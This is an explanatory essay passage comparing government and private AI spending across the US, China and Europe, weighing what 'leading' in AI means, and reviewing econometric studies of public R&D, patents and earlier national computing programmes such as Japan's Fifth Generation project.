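# Government spending on AI research and the race for leadership: does public investment decide who leads in AI?

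## What governments spend on AI, and what it means to lead

Governments have funded research on artificial intelligence since the 1950s. In the past decade or so they have also bought AI systems, taken stakes in AI companies and built computing centres. Many justify the spending by arguing that a country that falls behind others in AI will lose wealth, military strength or independence. Over the same period, private investors came to put far more money into AI than most governments do. Well-informed people disagree about whether government money still has much to do with who is ahead. Some of their disagreement is about the facts, and some comes from using "spending" and "leading" to mean different things.

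### How a government pays for AI

Public R&D is research and development that a government pays for, whoever carries it out. Its most familiar form is the research grant. For example, the US National Science Foundation leads a group of National AI Research Institutes. Federal agencies spent $118.5 million on these institutes in fiscal 2023, according to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research and totals agencies' spending on it.

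A government can also invest in companies in return for a stake in them. In March 2025, China announced a state venture fund of $138 billion for AI and other advanced technologies. A government can provide compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run AI models. European states do this jointly through EuroHPC, which buys supercomputers for researchers and firms to use. A government can also be a customer. US federal agencies committed $810 million to AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024, almost three quarters of it from the Department of Defense. Finally, a government can reduce companies' taxes. Since 1981, American companies have been able to subtract part of their qualifying research costs from their tax bill, whether or not the research concerns AI.

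Several of these are industrial policy, meaning government action to build up chosen industries through grants, investment, procurement, subsidies or protection. Industrial policy only partly overlaps with public R&D. A grant to a mathematician is public R&D but hardly industrial policy, and a state stake in a chatbot company, which is industrial policy, may pay for no research. Tax relief doesn't appear in any agency's research budget. Any single figure for a country's AI spending therefore has to include some of these measures and leave out others.

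### Public and private totals

In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up, recommended doubling federal non-defence spending on AI R&D every year, to reach $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Chris Borges and Yutong Deng, writing in *Innovation Lightbulb*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, put actual spending for fiscal 2025 at roughly $3.3 billion, about a fifth of the recommended amount.

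That $3.3 billion matches the $3,316.1 million that agencies had requested, according to NITRD's table, and actual spending can differ from a request. Here the difference is small. The estimates in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), which are based on the budget Congress enacted, add up to about $4.2 billion of AI R&D for fiscal 2025, or again $3.3 billion without the Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War) and its research agency, DARPA. For fiscal 2026 the White House requested less, just over $2.8 billion, of which about $2.2 billion was outside defence. NITRD notes that final spending in fields like this one tends to exceed the request. If non-defence spending stayed at its 2025 level, it would be about a tenth of the Commission's $32 billion.

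Private investment showed the opposite pattern. Borges and Deng cite more than $109 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2024. The 2025 figure was $285.9 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The table compares Stanford HAI's private figures with the figure closest to a public total for each place. The American public figure comes from NITRD and the other two from Stanford HAI.

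| | Private investment in AI companies, 2025 | Public money, nearest available count |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $285.9 billion | $4.2 billion of federal AI R&D in fiscal 2025 |
| China | $12.4 billion | An estimated $184 billion from state guidance funds into AI firms, 2000–2023 |
| Europe, with the UK | $20.9 billion | $3.7 billion of AI contracts, 2013–2024, without grants |

On these numbers, American investors put in nearly seventy times what the federal government spends on AI research, though the comparison is rough. The $285.9 billion in private investment is money that AI companies raised from venture capital, private equity and similar sources. It overstates private spending on research because the companies also use it for chips, salaries and sales staff. It understates total private spending on AI because it leaves out what established companies pay from their own revenue,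 such as the $40 billion that Google has promised for data centres in Texas through 2027. Still, no plausible adjustment would bring the federal research budget close to the private figure.

### Why the totals are hard to compare

Even careful estimates of one country's AI spending can differ. For 2024, NITRD reports about $3.9 billion in US federal AI R&D, while Stanford HAI finds about $5.9 billion in federal spending on AI. NITRD sorts research budgets by programme. Stanford HAI examines individual grants and contracts, including purchasing contracts, and counts the money committed to an award from the point where AI first appears in it.

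Spending totals also depend on what counts as an AI project. About 44 percent of NITRD's total for fiscal 2025 is for work that involves AI but has another main purpose, such as managing medical data, and the National Institutes of Health account for more than half of that portion. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* notes that the figures exclude classified programmes, so the defence share is probably too low, by an amount that outsiders cannot know.

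The European Union's member states spend separately, and the Union's own programmes come on top. Stanford HAI could not get systematic data on European grants, the usual way of paying for science, so it counted only contracts. Many of those contracts are framework agreements, whose published value is a ceiling on future purchases and a poor guide to actual spending. The table's European row also includes Britain, which left the Union in 2020 and accounts for $1.6 billion of the $3.7 billion in contracts. Taking Britain out of the private column leaves about $15 billion, with France ($4.4 billion) and Germany ($3.9 billion) the largest contributors.

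China is the hardest case because the line between public and private money there is unclear. Stanford HAI's figure of $12.4 billion in the table is plausible for what it measures. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* cites a Tsinghua University figure of 91.5 billion yuan (about $12.6 billion) for equity investment in all Chinese information technology in 2024. But outside equity is a minor source of funding in China. The same article reports that researchers led from Renmin University expect China's big technology companies to invest 490 billion yuan (about $68 billion) in AI in 2025, more than five times Stanford HAI's figure. Alibaba, for example, builds data centres with its own funds, which a count of venture deals leaves out. However, the 490 billion yuan also includes spending by the three large telecoms operators, which the Chinese state controls,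 so that part could be classed as either public or private.

The government figures are also hard to interpret. China Banking News puts the 2025 science and technology budget at 1.24 trillion yuan (about $170 billion), but that covers all fields. State-dominated banks lend trillions of yuan to small technology firms, and these cheap loans are a subsidy that no AI budget records. Government guidance funds combine public and other capital to invest in priority industries. Their $184 billion covers 24 years, an average of under $8 billion a year. Some of that money never belonged to the state, and some may also be counted as private investment, so adding the table's two columns together would be a mistake. Converting yuan to dollars at the exchange rate also understates how much of an engineer's time the money buys.

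Stanford HAI concludes that private-sector figures alone probably understate what China puts into AI, and that seems right. Chinese state bodies together probably also put more into AI than the US federal government does, though much of their money is investment meant to earn a return, while most of the American money is grants. Nobody can confidently estimate the difference from the published numbers.

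### Four meanings of leading

Most people take leading in AI to mean having the best model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their frontier models closed, which means they sell access but don't release the trained parameters, or weights. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. This distinction is useful for comparing nations because the best closed models are now American and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

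In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He took each open-weight model's score on an index that puts models from different years on one scale, then found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched it. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had 337, a score an Anthropic model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind.

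This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka also warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lead longer.

Other tests give different gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models in September by the length of task they can complete, measured in human working time, and found open models 4.4 months behind. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with secret questions. Developers can train for a public test, knowingly or not, so the larger figure deserves some weight. Estimates for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, show the risk of relying on any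 one method. Raschka puts it 130 days behind at release, but The Next Web (2026) reports that in Stanford's index it briefly drew level with the top American model that February, and that the two countries traded the lead several times afterwards.

At the end of 2026, American companies are clearly ahead of Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that on another index from the same testing firm, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model of any sort, scores 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. It adds that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months as the United States closes loopholes in its chip controls and American companies make it harder to train on their models' output. The race among the American companies is closer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly survey of the field, notes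 in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Anthropic's model leads only at its most expensive setting and ties with its rivals at the next setting down.

The United States has **the most compute**. It has 5,427 data centres by Stanford's count, as summarised in Whale Alert's *Stanford HAI 2026* (2026), though the number of data centres is a poor guide to how much computing power they contain.

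**Research and patents.** China leads in volume, with 23.2 percent of the world's AI publications and 69.7 percent of AI patent grants, according to the same summary. The United States has more of the high-impact patents, so which country leads depends on whether we measure quantity or influence. China's large share of patents may also reflect how readily a patent office grants them as much as it reflects invention.

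A country can also lead in AI by using it most widely. Economists call the spread of a technology through an economy diffusion, and a country can be good at invention but mediocre at diffusion, or the reverse. Stanford HAI ranks the United States 24th in the share of people who use generative AI, at 28.3 percent, far behind Singapore (61 percent) and the United Arab Emirates (54 percent). This ranking is uncertain, because the same chapter cites a survey in which 56 percent of American adults use generative AI.

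A country can also lead in use by building the models the world runs, but there is no clear leader by this measure. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models, seven of the ten busiest models in August 2026 were Chinese-built, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Earlier, from May to September 2025, closed providers took 96 percent of the revenue there. Chinese models are cheap, and OpenRouter's traffic excludes developers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

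### Four answers

People disagree about what makes a country the leader in AI and about whether a country should try to lead.

On the first view, leadership in AI rests on public money. The economist Mariana Mazzucato argued in *The Entrepreneurial State* that public investment was central to the internet and biotechnology, and Eesley, in *Why leading on AI innovation means thinking beyond 'market freedom'*, extends the point to today's AI. Borges and Deng write that federal agencies paid for early work on neural networks and language processing, which companies later built on. They argue that companies do too little basic research because they cannot capture all the gains, some of which go to people who didn't pay for it, an effect called a spillover. They also expect public money to crowd in private money, meaning that it attracts additional investment. A sceptic would expect crowding out,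 with the state paying for what companies would have done anyway. The argument is weaker as an account of who leads, because spillovers cross borders, and research that the US government paid for in the 1980s is also in Chinese textbooks.

Others hold that private capital decides who leads. They argue that frontier AI is now so expensive that only companies with investors behind them can build it, and that governments choose badly when they try to help. Their main evidence is the investment figures. Their best-known scholarly support comes from Josh Lerner's *Boulevard of Broken Dreams* (2009), which documents, in Eesley's summary, that most government attempts to engineer innovation underperform. In economists' terms, the claim is that the elasticity of national leadership with respect to public budgets is close to zero, meaning that a one percent change in those budgets would produce almost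 no percentage change in leadership. But the United States had 23 times China's private investment in 2025 and yet, in the spring of 2026, led on model performance by less than three percentage points, as The Next Web stressed. This is less of a problem for the private-capital view if China's real spending is several times the recorded figure, but then some of the unrecorded spending may be state money. Eesley thinks both camps neglect the institutions between laboratory and market, such as university technology-transfer offices.

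The White House states most plainly the view that the race is real and must be won. NITRD's supplement, a White House document, declares that "America is in a race for global technology dominance", and the administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 predicts that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". A race here means a contest in which reaching a given quality before a rival is worth more than reaching it later. The value of being first depends largely on whether it brings something a follower cannot get back. If a rival catches up after three months, the lead is worth little unless those months settle a standard or a military balance. Believing in the race does not necessarily mean supporting public research funding. The NITRD supplement also contains the request to cut federal AI R&D by about a third.

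Finally, some people think the race itself is the danger. They worry that competitors will put too little into safety effort (the time, money or compute devoted to lowering the chance of harm rather than raising capability) because whoever stops to be careful falls behind. Mowshowitz, one of the blunter of them, argues in *AI #197* that nobody has a good plan even for a superintelligence that does as it should, or reason to think they could build one that does, and that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company with the highest-scoring public model, takes a milder view. His late 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2" sets out what he wants from AI legislation and what his company has already done alone.

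## How research funding turns into inventions: the statistical evidence

The main economic argument for public research funding rests on spillovers rather than on rivalry between nations. A company's research also benefits its competitors, who read its patents, hire its engineers and copy its products. *Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, cites an estimate by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen that R&D returns roughly 60 percent to society and 15 percent to the company that pays for it. Companies decide based on their own return, so if investors in a risky project want 20 percent, they will reject one that returns 15 percent to them, even if it would return 60 percent to society. Both figures are averages, however, and the projects that a government would add are ones that companies rejected, so their returns could be higher or lower.

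Research is also hard to finance. An inventor seeking money has to explain the idea to investors, who may then be able to use it without paying. If the project fails, there is little for a bank to seize. Investors therefore ask for high returns or quick results, which hurts young firms and long projects most. Liu and colleagues think this problem is severe in AI, because chips and staff cost a lot up front and most of the reward goes to whoever has the best product. That may have been true in the 2010s, the period they study, but it is hard to believe of the leading laboratories now, given how much private money American AI companies raise. The spillover argument is more convincing, because even a well-funded company has little reason to pay for discoveries that its competitors will use.

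A government can respond with tax relief, which lets companies choose the projects and so tends to reward work they would have done anyway. It can instead choose projects itself through grants and contracts, but then it risks choosing badly. The market-failure argument establishes only that there is a gap in research funding, so data are needed to determine whether public money fills it.

### Why a simple comparison misleads

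Regions with a lot of public research money also tend to have a lot of inventors. This would be true even if the money achieved nothing, because governments often fund places that are already strong. But some programmes send money to regions that lag behind, which can hide the funding's benefits. A simple correlation between funding and patents mixes these effects, so nobody can know in advance whether it overstates or understates what the funding achieves.

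The ideal way to test whether funding causes inventions would be to hand out research budgets by lottery. Economists look for something similar, called an instrument. This is a factor that changes how much funding a place gets for reasons unrelated to how inventive it is, and that affects inventions only through the funding. They often use defence research spending, which governments raise after terrorist attacks, during wars and when neighbours rearm, not because one region's engineers have become more inventive. If inventions rise with this spending, it is more plausible that the money was the cause.

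The weak point is the assumption that the instrument affects the outcome only through the funding. No statistical test can fully confirm this, so readers have to judge whether it is believable.

### Public R&D and AI patents in Europe

Evgenidis, Fasianos and Papapanagiotou (2025) provide the most direct estimate for AI in *Can Public R&D Drive AI Innovation?* They used patents at the European Patent Office from 2003 to 2021 and assigned each to a region by where its inventors lived.

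To find the AI patents, the researchers read and labelled 2,064 patents by hand, about half of them AI, and trained a naive Bayes classifier on the titles and abstracts. This simple program counts how often each word appears in AI and non-AI patents, then adds up the evidence from each word as though words occurred independently. The most informative words included "method", "data" and "image". The classifier labelled 208,634 of roughly 1.37 million patents as AI, or about 15 percent.

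This definition of AI is very broad. It counts 14 percent of European patents as AI in 2003, long before the methods behind today's chatbots existed. The study's justification for the breadth is fair, since keyword searches miss inventions whose vocabulary has since changed. But because half of the classifier's training sample was AI, it may also label too many patents as AI in the full set, where the true share is lower. About half of the hand-labelled AI examples concerned computer vision and about a third speech recognition, so the study is largely about cameras, microphones and the software behind them.

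The core of the statistical model is

ln(AI patents per head, this year) = β × ln(public R&D per head, last year) + region effect + year effect + controls.

The region effect controls for permanent differences between regions such as Paris and Stockholm, and the year effect controls for changes that affected all regions at once. Because patents and funding are both measured in logarithms, β is the elasticity of patents with respect to funding. For the instrument, Evgenidis and colleagues multiplied each country's defence R&D by the share of a region's workers who had public-sector jobs in 2002. When a country's defence R&D grows, the instrument therefore predicts a larger increase in funding in regions where the state was already a big employer. In the data, a one percent rise in the instrument goes with a 0.43 percent rise in the region's public R&D, as predicted.

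With the instrument, the elasticity is 0.27. *From Funding to Frontier* (Evgenidis, Fasianos and colleagues, 2025), a version of the study for the European Commission's research centre, gives the same figure. It doesn't count as a replication because it is the same work with one more author.

Without the instrument, the elasticity is only 0.05. The paper attributes the difference to errors in the regional funding data, which would pull the simple estimate towards zero. This is plausible, since up to a third of the values for some regions were missing and had to be filled in. But if the main worry was that governments favour strong regions, the instrument should have lowered the estimate, and it raised it fivefold. The data may be that noisy, governments may favour weak regions more than people think, or the instrument may pick up something besides research money. A military scare leads governments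 to buy more equipment as well as more research, and a company that makes radar or thermal cameras might patent more because it has more orders. The instrument easily passes the usual tests of strength, but those tests only show that it predicts funding.

Adding a region's past AI patents to the model lowers the estimate to 0.21, or to 0.18 with a full set of economic controls. The estimate is lower mostly because it now covers only the first year's effect, and about a third of any change in patents carries over into the next year. If the extra funding lasts, the effects accumulate to 0.21 / (1 − 0.32), or about 0.31. A more serious limitation is that the effect is borderline and not statistically significant from 2003 to 2014, and becomes clear only from 2015. The paper's explanation is that public money became more effective, but it could also be that public money helps most once a field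 has taken off for other reasons.

### What an elasticity of 0.27 would mean

If the elasticity stays constant, patents grow in proportion to funding raised to the power 0.27. Doubling public R&D funding would then increase AI patents by about 21 percent (2^0.27 ≈ 1.21). To double the number of patents, a government would have to multiply its funding by about 13 (2^(1/0.27)). The table gives the same calculations for the estimate without the instrument and for the two ends of the 95 percent confidence interval around 0.27, calculated from the published standard error.

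| Elasticity | Extra AI patents from doubling public R&D | Funding increase needed to double AI patents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (no instrument) | 4% | about a millionfold |
| 0.13 (low end) | 9% | about 200-fold |
| 0.27 (main estimate) | 21% | about 13-fold |
| 0.41 (high end) | 33% | about 5-fold |

The right-hand column is mainly a warning against extrapolating too far. The study relies on ordinary changes in regional budgets, and Europe has no experience of a thirteenfold increase. The assumption of a constant elasticity probably works for a 10 percent change but may be badly wrong for a change of 1,000 percent. With spending on that scale, there might be too few researchers to hire, or a new industry might grow and attract them from abroad.

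The 0.27 estimate also covers all public R&D in a region, including medicine, farming and physics, so it doesn't measure the effect of doubling a government's AI budget. Suppose AI receives 5 percent of a region's public research money. Doubling the AI budget raises the total by 5 percent, and the formula gives only 1.3 percent more AI patents. This is surely too low, since money for AI research should produce more AI than money for other fields. But the study has no separate figure for AI funding, so the 0.27 figure doesn't directly support spending on an AI programme.

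Public R&D spending can be worthwhile even if the elasticity is well below one. Invention also depends on business research and trained people, so increasing public R&D alone will usually produce a less than proportional gain. Whether 21 percent more patents justifies doubling the budget depends on the value of the patents, which a patent count doesn't measure.

### National AI policies in 42 countries

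Liu and colleagues studied what happened to individual inventors after their governments began to support AI. They took national programmes aimed at AI in 42 countries from the OECD's policy database and compared them with about 1.57 million AI patent filings from 2006 to 2019.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose inventors in a country with a new policy go from 10 patents to 12, while inventors elsewhere go from 10 to 13. The method estimates the policy's effect as minus one patent, even though output rose, because it assumes the first group would also have gained three without the policy. Comparing each inventor with their own past removes fixed differences in talent and national culture.

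Countries adopted AI policies in different years. The study dates the first US policy to 2011, when the National Robotics Initiative began, and China's to several years later. Using American inventors as the untreated comparison for Chinese ones would therefore be a mistake, because the Americans had already been under a policy for years. To avoid this, the study uses a "stacked" version of the method, which builds a separate dataset for each group of adopters, compares that group only with countries that had no AI policy yet, and then pools the datasets.

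After a policy began, the share of an inventor's patents that were novel rose by 2.8 percentage points, about 11 percent of the average. A patent counted as novel if no other patent filed that year closely resembled it in wording. Inventors also filed about 9 percent fewer AI patents than a comparison with inventors elsewhere suggested they would, and the average patent received about 30 percent fewer citations from later patents. The decline was relative, as inventors' output in the countries with policies still grew each year, but more slowly than elsewhere.

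The paper interprets the results as a J-curve, in which a shift to riskier work lowers output before raising it. It does find that novel patents are riskier. They are about 30 percent more likely than others to receive no citations, and nearly twice as likely to be among the most cited 0.1 percent. Output begins to recover about three years after a policy starts. By the eighth year, the number of breakthrough patents (the most cited 1 percent) is above the comparison level, but the total number of patents is still below it.

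The recovery is encouraging, but the evidence for it is limited. The patent data end in 2019, so only countries that acted in 2011, including the United States, can have an eighth year of data. For most of the 42 countries, the data end before the later part of the curve.

The evidence for the explanation is also weaker than the evidence for the decline. In the paper's own figures, novel patents receive 1.3 percent more citations on average than other patents, so a small shift towards them should have left average citations about the same or slightly higher. The shift can't by itself account for a 30 percent drop. Exploration might still have reduced output in ways that patents don't record, such as projects that failed before anyone filed a patent, but something else probably contributed to the decline too.

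The results hold when China, the United States or both are excluded. Excluding China matters because its patenting boomed while it still served as a comparison for earlier adopters, which could have driven the results. Patents outside AI show a much smaller fall that is not statistically significant, so a general slump is unlikely. Secrecy could also reduce patenting without reducing invention, but patenting in military AI, where secrecy should be strongest, shows no significant change. This is some evidence against state secrecy as the explanation, but little evidence about whether companies are keeping commercial methods to themselves.

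The type of policy also matters. Grants, investment and computing infrastructure were associated with more novelty and fewer patents, as in the sample as a whole. Guidance and regulation were associated with less novelty and fewer patents. The researchers suspect that standards and ethical guidelines restrict experimentation, but say this needs more research. Many of these policies were also in European countries, which may differ in other ways. Support for public research institutes and individual researchers raised novelty, while support for small firms lowered novelty but produced more patents.

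*Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, an earlier draft of the same study by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, interprets the results differently. It begins with the decline, calls it counterintuitive, and suggests that governments made it worse by failing to pick the most promising projects. The later version begins with novelty and presents the decline as a temporary drawback. Both rely partly on the finding that American patents with government funding are less likely than others to become top breakthroughs. The draft treats this as a sign of poor selection. The later version treats it as consistent with a government that accepts failure, and adds that if funded projects always succeeded, companies would probably have paid for them anyway. By that reasoning, it is hard to imagine a result that would count against the policy. The statistics are informative, but they don't show whether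 a government is taking worthwhile risks or choosing badly.

### Government-funded patents and American productivity

A patent count gives a trivial invention the same weight as a great one. In *The Public Origins of American Innovation*, Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues (2026) tried to measure patents' effect on the economy. They sorted more than seven million American patents into three groups. About 97 percent were privately funded and privately owned, about 1 percent belonged to the government, and the remaining 2 percent were government-funded but privately owned, often by universities.

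The study tracked the economy after rises in each kind of patent between 1950 and 2015 that could not be predicted from recent GDP, share prices, interest rates, research spending or other patenting. It found that patents with public funding and private owners, which make up 2 percent of all patents, explain roughly 20 percent of medium-term fluctuations in GDP and in productivity, the amount the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital.

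The fifth is a share of the economy's fluctuations around its expected path, not of economic growth. Something that contributes the same amount every year could be responsible for a lot of growth and explain none of the fluctuations. The result does support the view that swings in publicly funded invention go with surprisingly large swings in the economy. *Public Money, Private Innovation*, a column by the same team, estimates that productivity in 2007 would have been 5 to 10 percent higher if government-funded invention had kept up its 1990s pace.

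Gazzani and colleagues rightly describe their results as correlations. Publicly funded patents draw more on basic science, and a burst of scientific opportunity could produce both more grant-funded patents and more growth. A newer paper by the team, *Where Do Technology Shocks Come From?* (2026), adds outside instruments and reaches the same one-fifth figure, which makes the result more credible. It also estimates that the social return to public R&D is about twice the return to private R&D, but this estimate comes from an economic model and depends on its assumptions.

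Public money also paid for expensive failures. A nuclear-powered aircraft programme ran from 1946 to 1961 without producing a usable technology, and the solar company Solyndra went bankrupt despite Energy Department support. But public money also helped produce PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's search engine, which grew out of Stanford research funded by the National Science Foundation. Because selected examples can support either side of the argument about public funding, an average over all the patents is useful.

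The link between publicly funded patents and later productivity varies widely by agency. It is strongest for patents funded by the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, and weaker for those funded by the Defense Department, which funded more patents than any other agency. The European estimate relies entirely on changes in defence research, so if military research is less useful to the wider economy, that estimate may understate the effect of civilian research funding.

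### Whether public money replaces private money

If public funding completely crowds out private research spending, companies spend the money they save on things other than research, and total research barely changes. Public research could instead crowd in private spending by making more problems profitable for companies to work on.

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested this with data on industries across OECD countries and on individual French firms. Like the European AI study, theirs uses changes in defence research as an instrument. They found that when a government funded more research in an industry, companies in that industry later spent more of their own money on research, an effect known as crowding in. Productivity rose too, though Fornaro (2026), in *The impact of R&D policies*, describes that effect as relatively small.

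Fornaro's review covers about twenty years of such studies, most of which reach similar conclusions. Business Finland, a state agency that awards innovation grants, paid for the review, but Fornaro reports many unflattering results. In one earlier survey, about 60 percent of studies found crowding in, and the rest found crowding out or no clear effect. In another, older studies tended to find crowding out and newer ones crowding in. Newer studies deserve more weight because they generally have better data and methods, but journals also prefer clear positive results. When Dimos and colleagues combined 52 studies and corrected for this bias, they could still reject crowding out, but private research responded only weakly to public support.

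Estimates of how much additional research tax relief produces also vary. A study of 23 OECD countries found that each dollar of relief led to 24 cents of additional research in the short run. The relief stimulated research, but companies used most of the money for other purposes. Studies of American firms and small Canadian firms found more than a dollar of additional research per dollar of relief.

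The results become less certain further along the path from money to growth. In Finland, Fornaro and colleagues found in 2020 that grants led firms to spend more on research and hire more researchers, but they found no significant gain in labour productivity. Chinese firms responded to tax incentives partly by relabelling other expenses as research. In California, tax credits increased patenting, but the new patents stayed close to what firms already knew, and some served to block competitors. A study of the American space race found that government spending raised output in the industries involved by only about 40 cents per dollar.

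The delays are also long. Fieldhouse and Mertens, whose work Fornaro also reviews, found that American civilian research raises productivity only after more than eight years, and found no similar effect for defence research. Other studies do find an effect for defence research, also after many years. Such delays are a problem for a government that justifies the spending by a race in which companies release new models every few months, though they are acceptable if the aim is a richer country in 2040.

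It is doubtful how far these findings apply to the companies that build frontier models, because public support seems to do most for firms that are short of money. British tax credits had large effects in a study of small firms, and the researchers suggest that a shortage of money may be one reason. Grants in northern Italy also raised patenting most among smaller companies. Gazzani and colleagues found that American start-ups contribute more to growth than established firms only when they have public funding. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are not short of money in this sense, so a research grant is unlikely to change what they spend. Public money is more likely to reach them indirectly, through people trained at universities and discoveries that no company wanted to pay for. Fornaro's review provides some support for this, since it reports that European firms near publicly funded university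 clusters and working in related fields increased their own research spending.

### A comparison of two leaders

The studies so far test whether more public money leads to more inventions. In "Pathways to Technological Hegemony", Amâncio Jorge de Oliveira, Janina Onuki and Rodrigo Pedrosa Lyra instead examine what makes a country lead in AI. According to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, they compare the United States and China by giving each a yes or no on five conditions: regulation, government investment, a dynamic private sector, military integration and dependence on foreign semiconductors. They conclude that government investment and military integration are the decisive factors.

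The method, qualitative comparative analysis, looks for conditions that are always present when an outcome occurs (necessary) or always followed by it (sufficient). It can be useful with a few dozen varied cases, but this study has only two countries, both of them leaders. Any condition they share will look necessary, and any other will look unnecessary. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and two countries can cover at most two of those. Because the comparison includes no country that failed to lead, it can't show that heavy state spending separates leaders from the rest. The same reasoning would make large populations and many universities decisive, since both countries have those too.

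Coding each factor as yes or no adds to the problem. Private dynamism could be ruled out as necessary only if one of the two countries was coded as lacking it. That country was presumably China, even though its private companies include Alibaba and Moonshot AI. On a scale from low to high, both countries might have scored well, and private dynamism would then have looked as necessary as government investment.

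A wider comparison casts doubt on the conclusion. In the policy data that Liu and colleagues collected, Saudi Arabia had the largest average annual budget for AI policies, at about $6 billion, followed by the United Kingdom at $4.2 billion. China had $2.6 billion and the United States $1.7 billion. Announced budgets are unreliable, and the American figure leaves out defence. Still, if government investment were sufficient for leadership, Saudi Arabia should be near the front. The data don't rule out that state money is necessary, and it may well be. Inkstick reports that Liu and colleagues want the comparison extended to the European Union, Japan and India, which would help, especially if some of these are not leaders.

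### What patents leave out

Most of the better evidence in this section uses patent counts to measure invention, but these are a poor guide to who builds frontier models. In the 1990s Japan filed nearly half of the world's AI patents, according to Liu and colleagues, yet no Japanese model is among the leaders at the end of 2026. China overtook the United States in 2018 and filed about half of the world total in 2019, but the best closed models are American. The same mismatch appears within Europe. For 2021, Evgenidis and colleagues counted 1,550 AI patents in the Stockholm region and 144 in the western part of inner London, where Google DeepMind, probably the most important AI laboratory in Europe, has its headquarters. Patents by DeepMind staff who live in other regions are counted there, but this can hardly explain a tenfold gap.

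Much of what makes a frontier model good doesn't suit a patent. A company can keep its training data and methods secret, but would have to publish them to patent them. The most important ideas may appear in papers instead. Liu and colleagues trace today's language models to "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design those models use. Much of a model's quality also comes from compute, which isn't counted as an invention. The data also stop too early, before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They end in 2015 for the American productivity study, in 2019 for the 42 countries and in 2021 for the European regions.

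Patent counts can mislead a government that is judging its research policy, because they can rise when public funding is cut. Babina and colleagues, in a study that Fornaro reviews, looked at American university researchers who lost a large part of their federal funding. These researchers published fewer papers and started fewer companies but filed more patents, apparently because they turned to private sponsors. The additional patents were cited less and had narrower uses.

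Even with better measures of invention, we could not infer much about how countries rank, because the benefits of research cross borders. Moretti and colleagues found that when one government funds research in an industry, private research in the same industry also rises in other countries. Myers and Lanahan, also in Fornaro's review, found that inventors abroad built on work funded by US Energy Department grants. In the 42-country study, the share of citations that crossed borders rose after governments adopted AI policies. These spillovers benefit the world as a whole and are part of the reason the social return to research is so high, but they also mean that some of a government's spending helps the countries it hopes to beat.

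Some of the benefit stays in the country that funds the research. Gross and Sampat found that inventors in American counties where the government funded research during the Second World War were still patenting more in the same fields decades later, as companies and skilled workers gathered there. American firms also pulled ahead of foreign firms in the funded fields. So public research can change a country's position when people and companies settle around it. But that took decades, and the wartime programme was far larger relative to the research of its day than any government's AI budget is now.

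## Earlier national programmes in computing and AI

Statistical studies can show whether public money tends to produce more inventions, but they are little help in judging a government's attempt to take the lead. In the 1980s, Japan, the United States, Britain and the European Community each made such an attempt, with a large computing programme that included artificial intelligence among its aims. Each had a foreign rival in mind. American companies led the computer industry both before and after these programmes.

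| Programme | Years | Cost | Rival | Main technical bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, Japan | Fiscal 1982–1992 | ¥54 billion | American computer makers | Logic programming on purpose-built parallel machines |
| Strategic Computing, United States | 1983–1993 | $1.0 billion | The Soviet Union, and Japan when addressing Congress | Expert systems, computer vision, parallel computers |
| Alvey, Britain | 1983–1988 | £350 million, about £200 million of it public | Japan | Chips, software, expert systems |
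| ESPRIT (first phase), European Community | 1984–1988 | About 1.5 billion ECU, half of it public | The United States and Japan | Chips, software, office and factory systems |

The Japanese and American figures are public spending. The British and European figures are planned totals, with funding shared between governments and companies. The ECU was the European Community's accounting currency before the euro.

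### Japan's Fifth Generation project

By 1979 Japan's computer makers had largely caught up with foreign technology, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted a pioneering project. Its committees held well over a hundred meetings before settling on a design in 1981, according to *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), a report from the US Navy's research office in Tokyo that includes an account by project researcher Koichi Furukawa. Engineers had classified earlier generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, but the fifth would be distinguished by its ability to reason from stored knowledge.

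The planners chose logic programming, in which the programmer writes down facts and rules instead of spelling out each step, and the computer deduces what follows. Given who is whose parent and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, for example, it can deduce who is whose grandparent. Many deductions can run at once, so the planners wanted a special machine with about a thousand processors that could make 100 million to a billion deductions a second.

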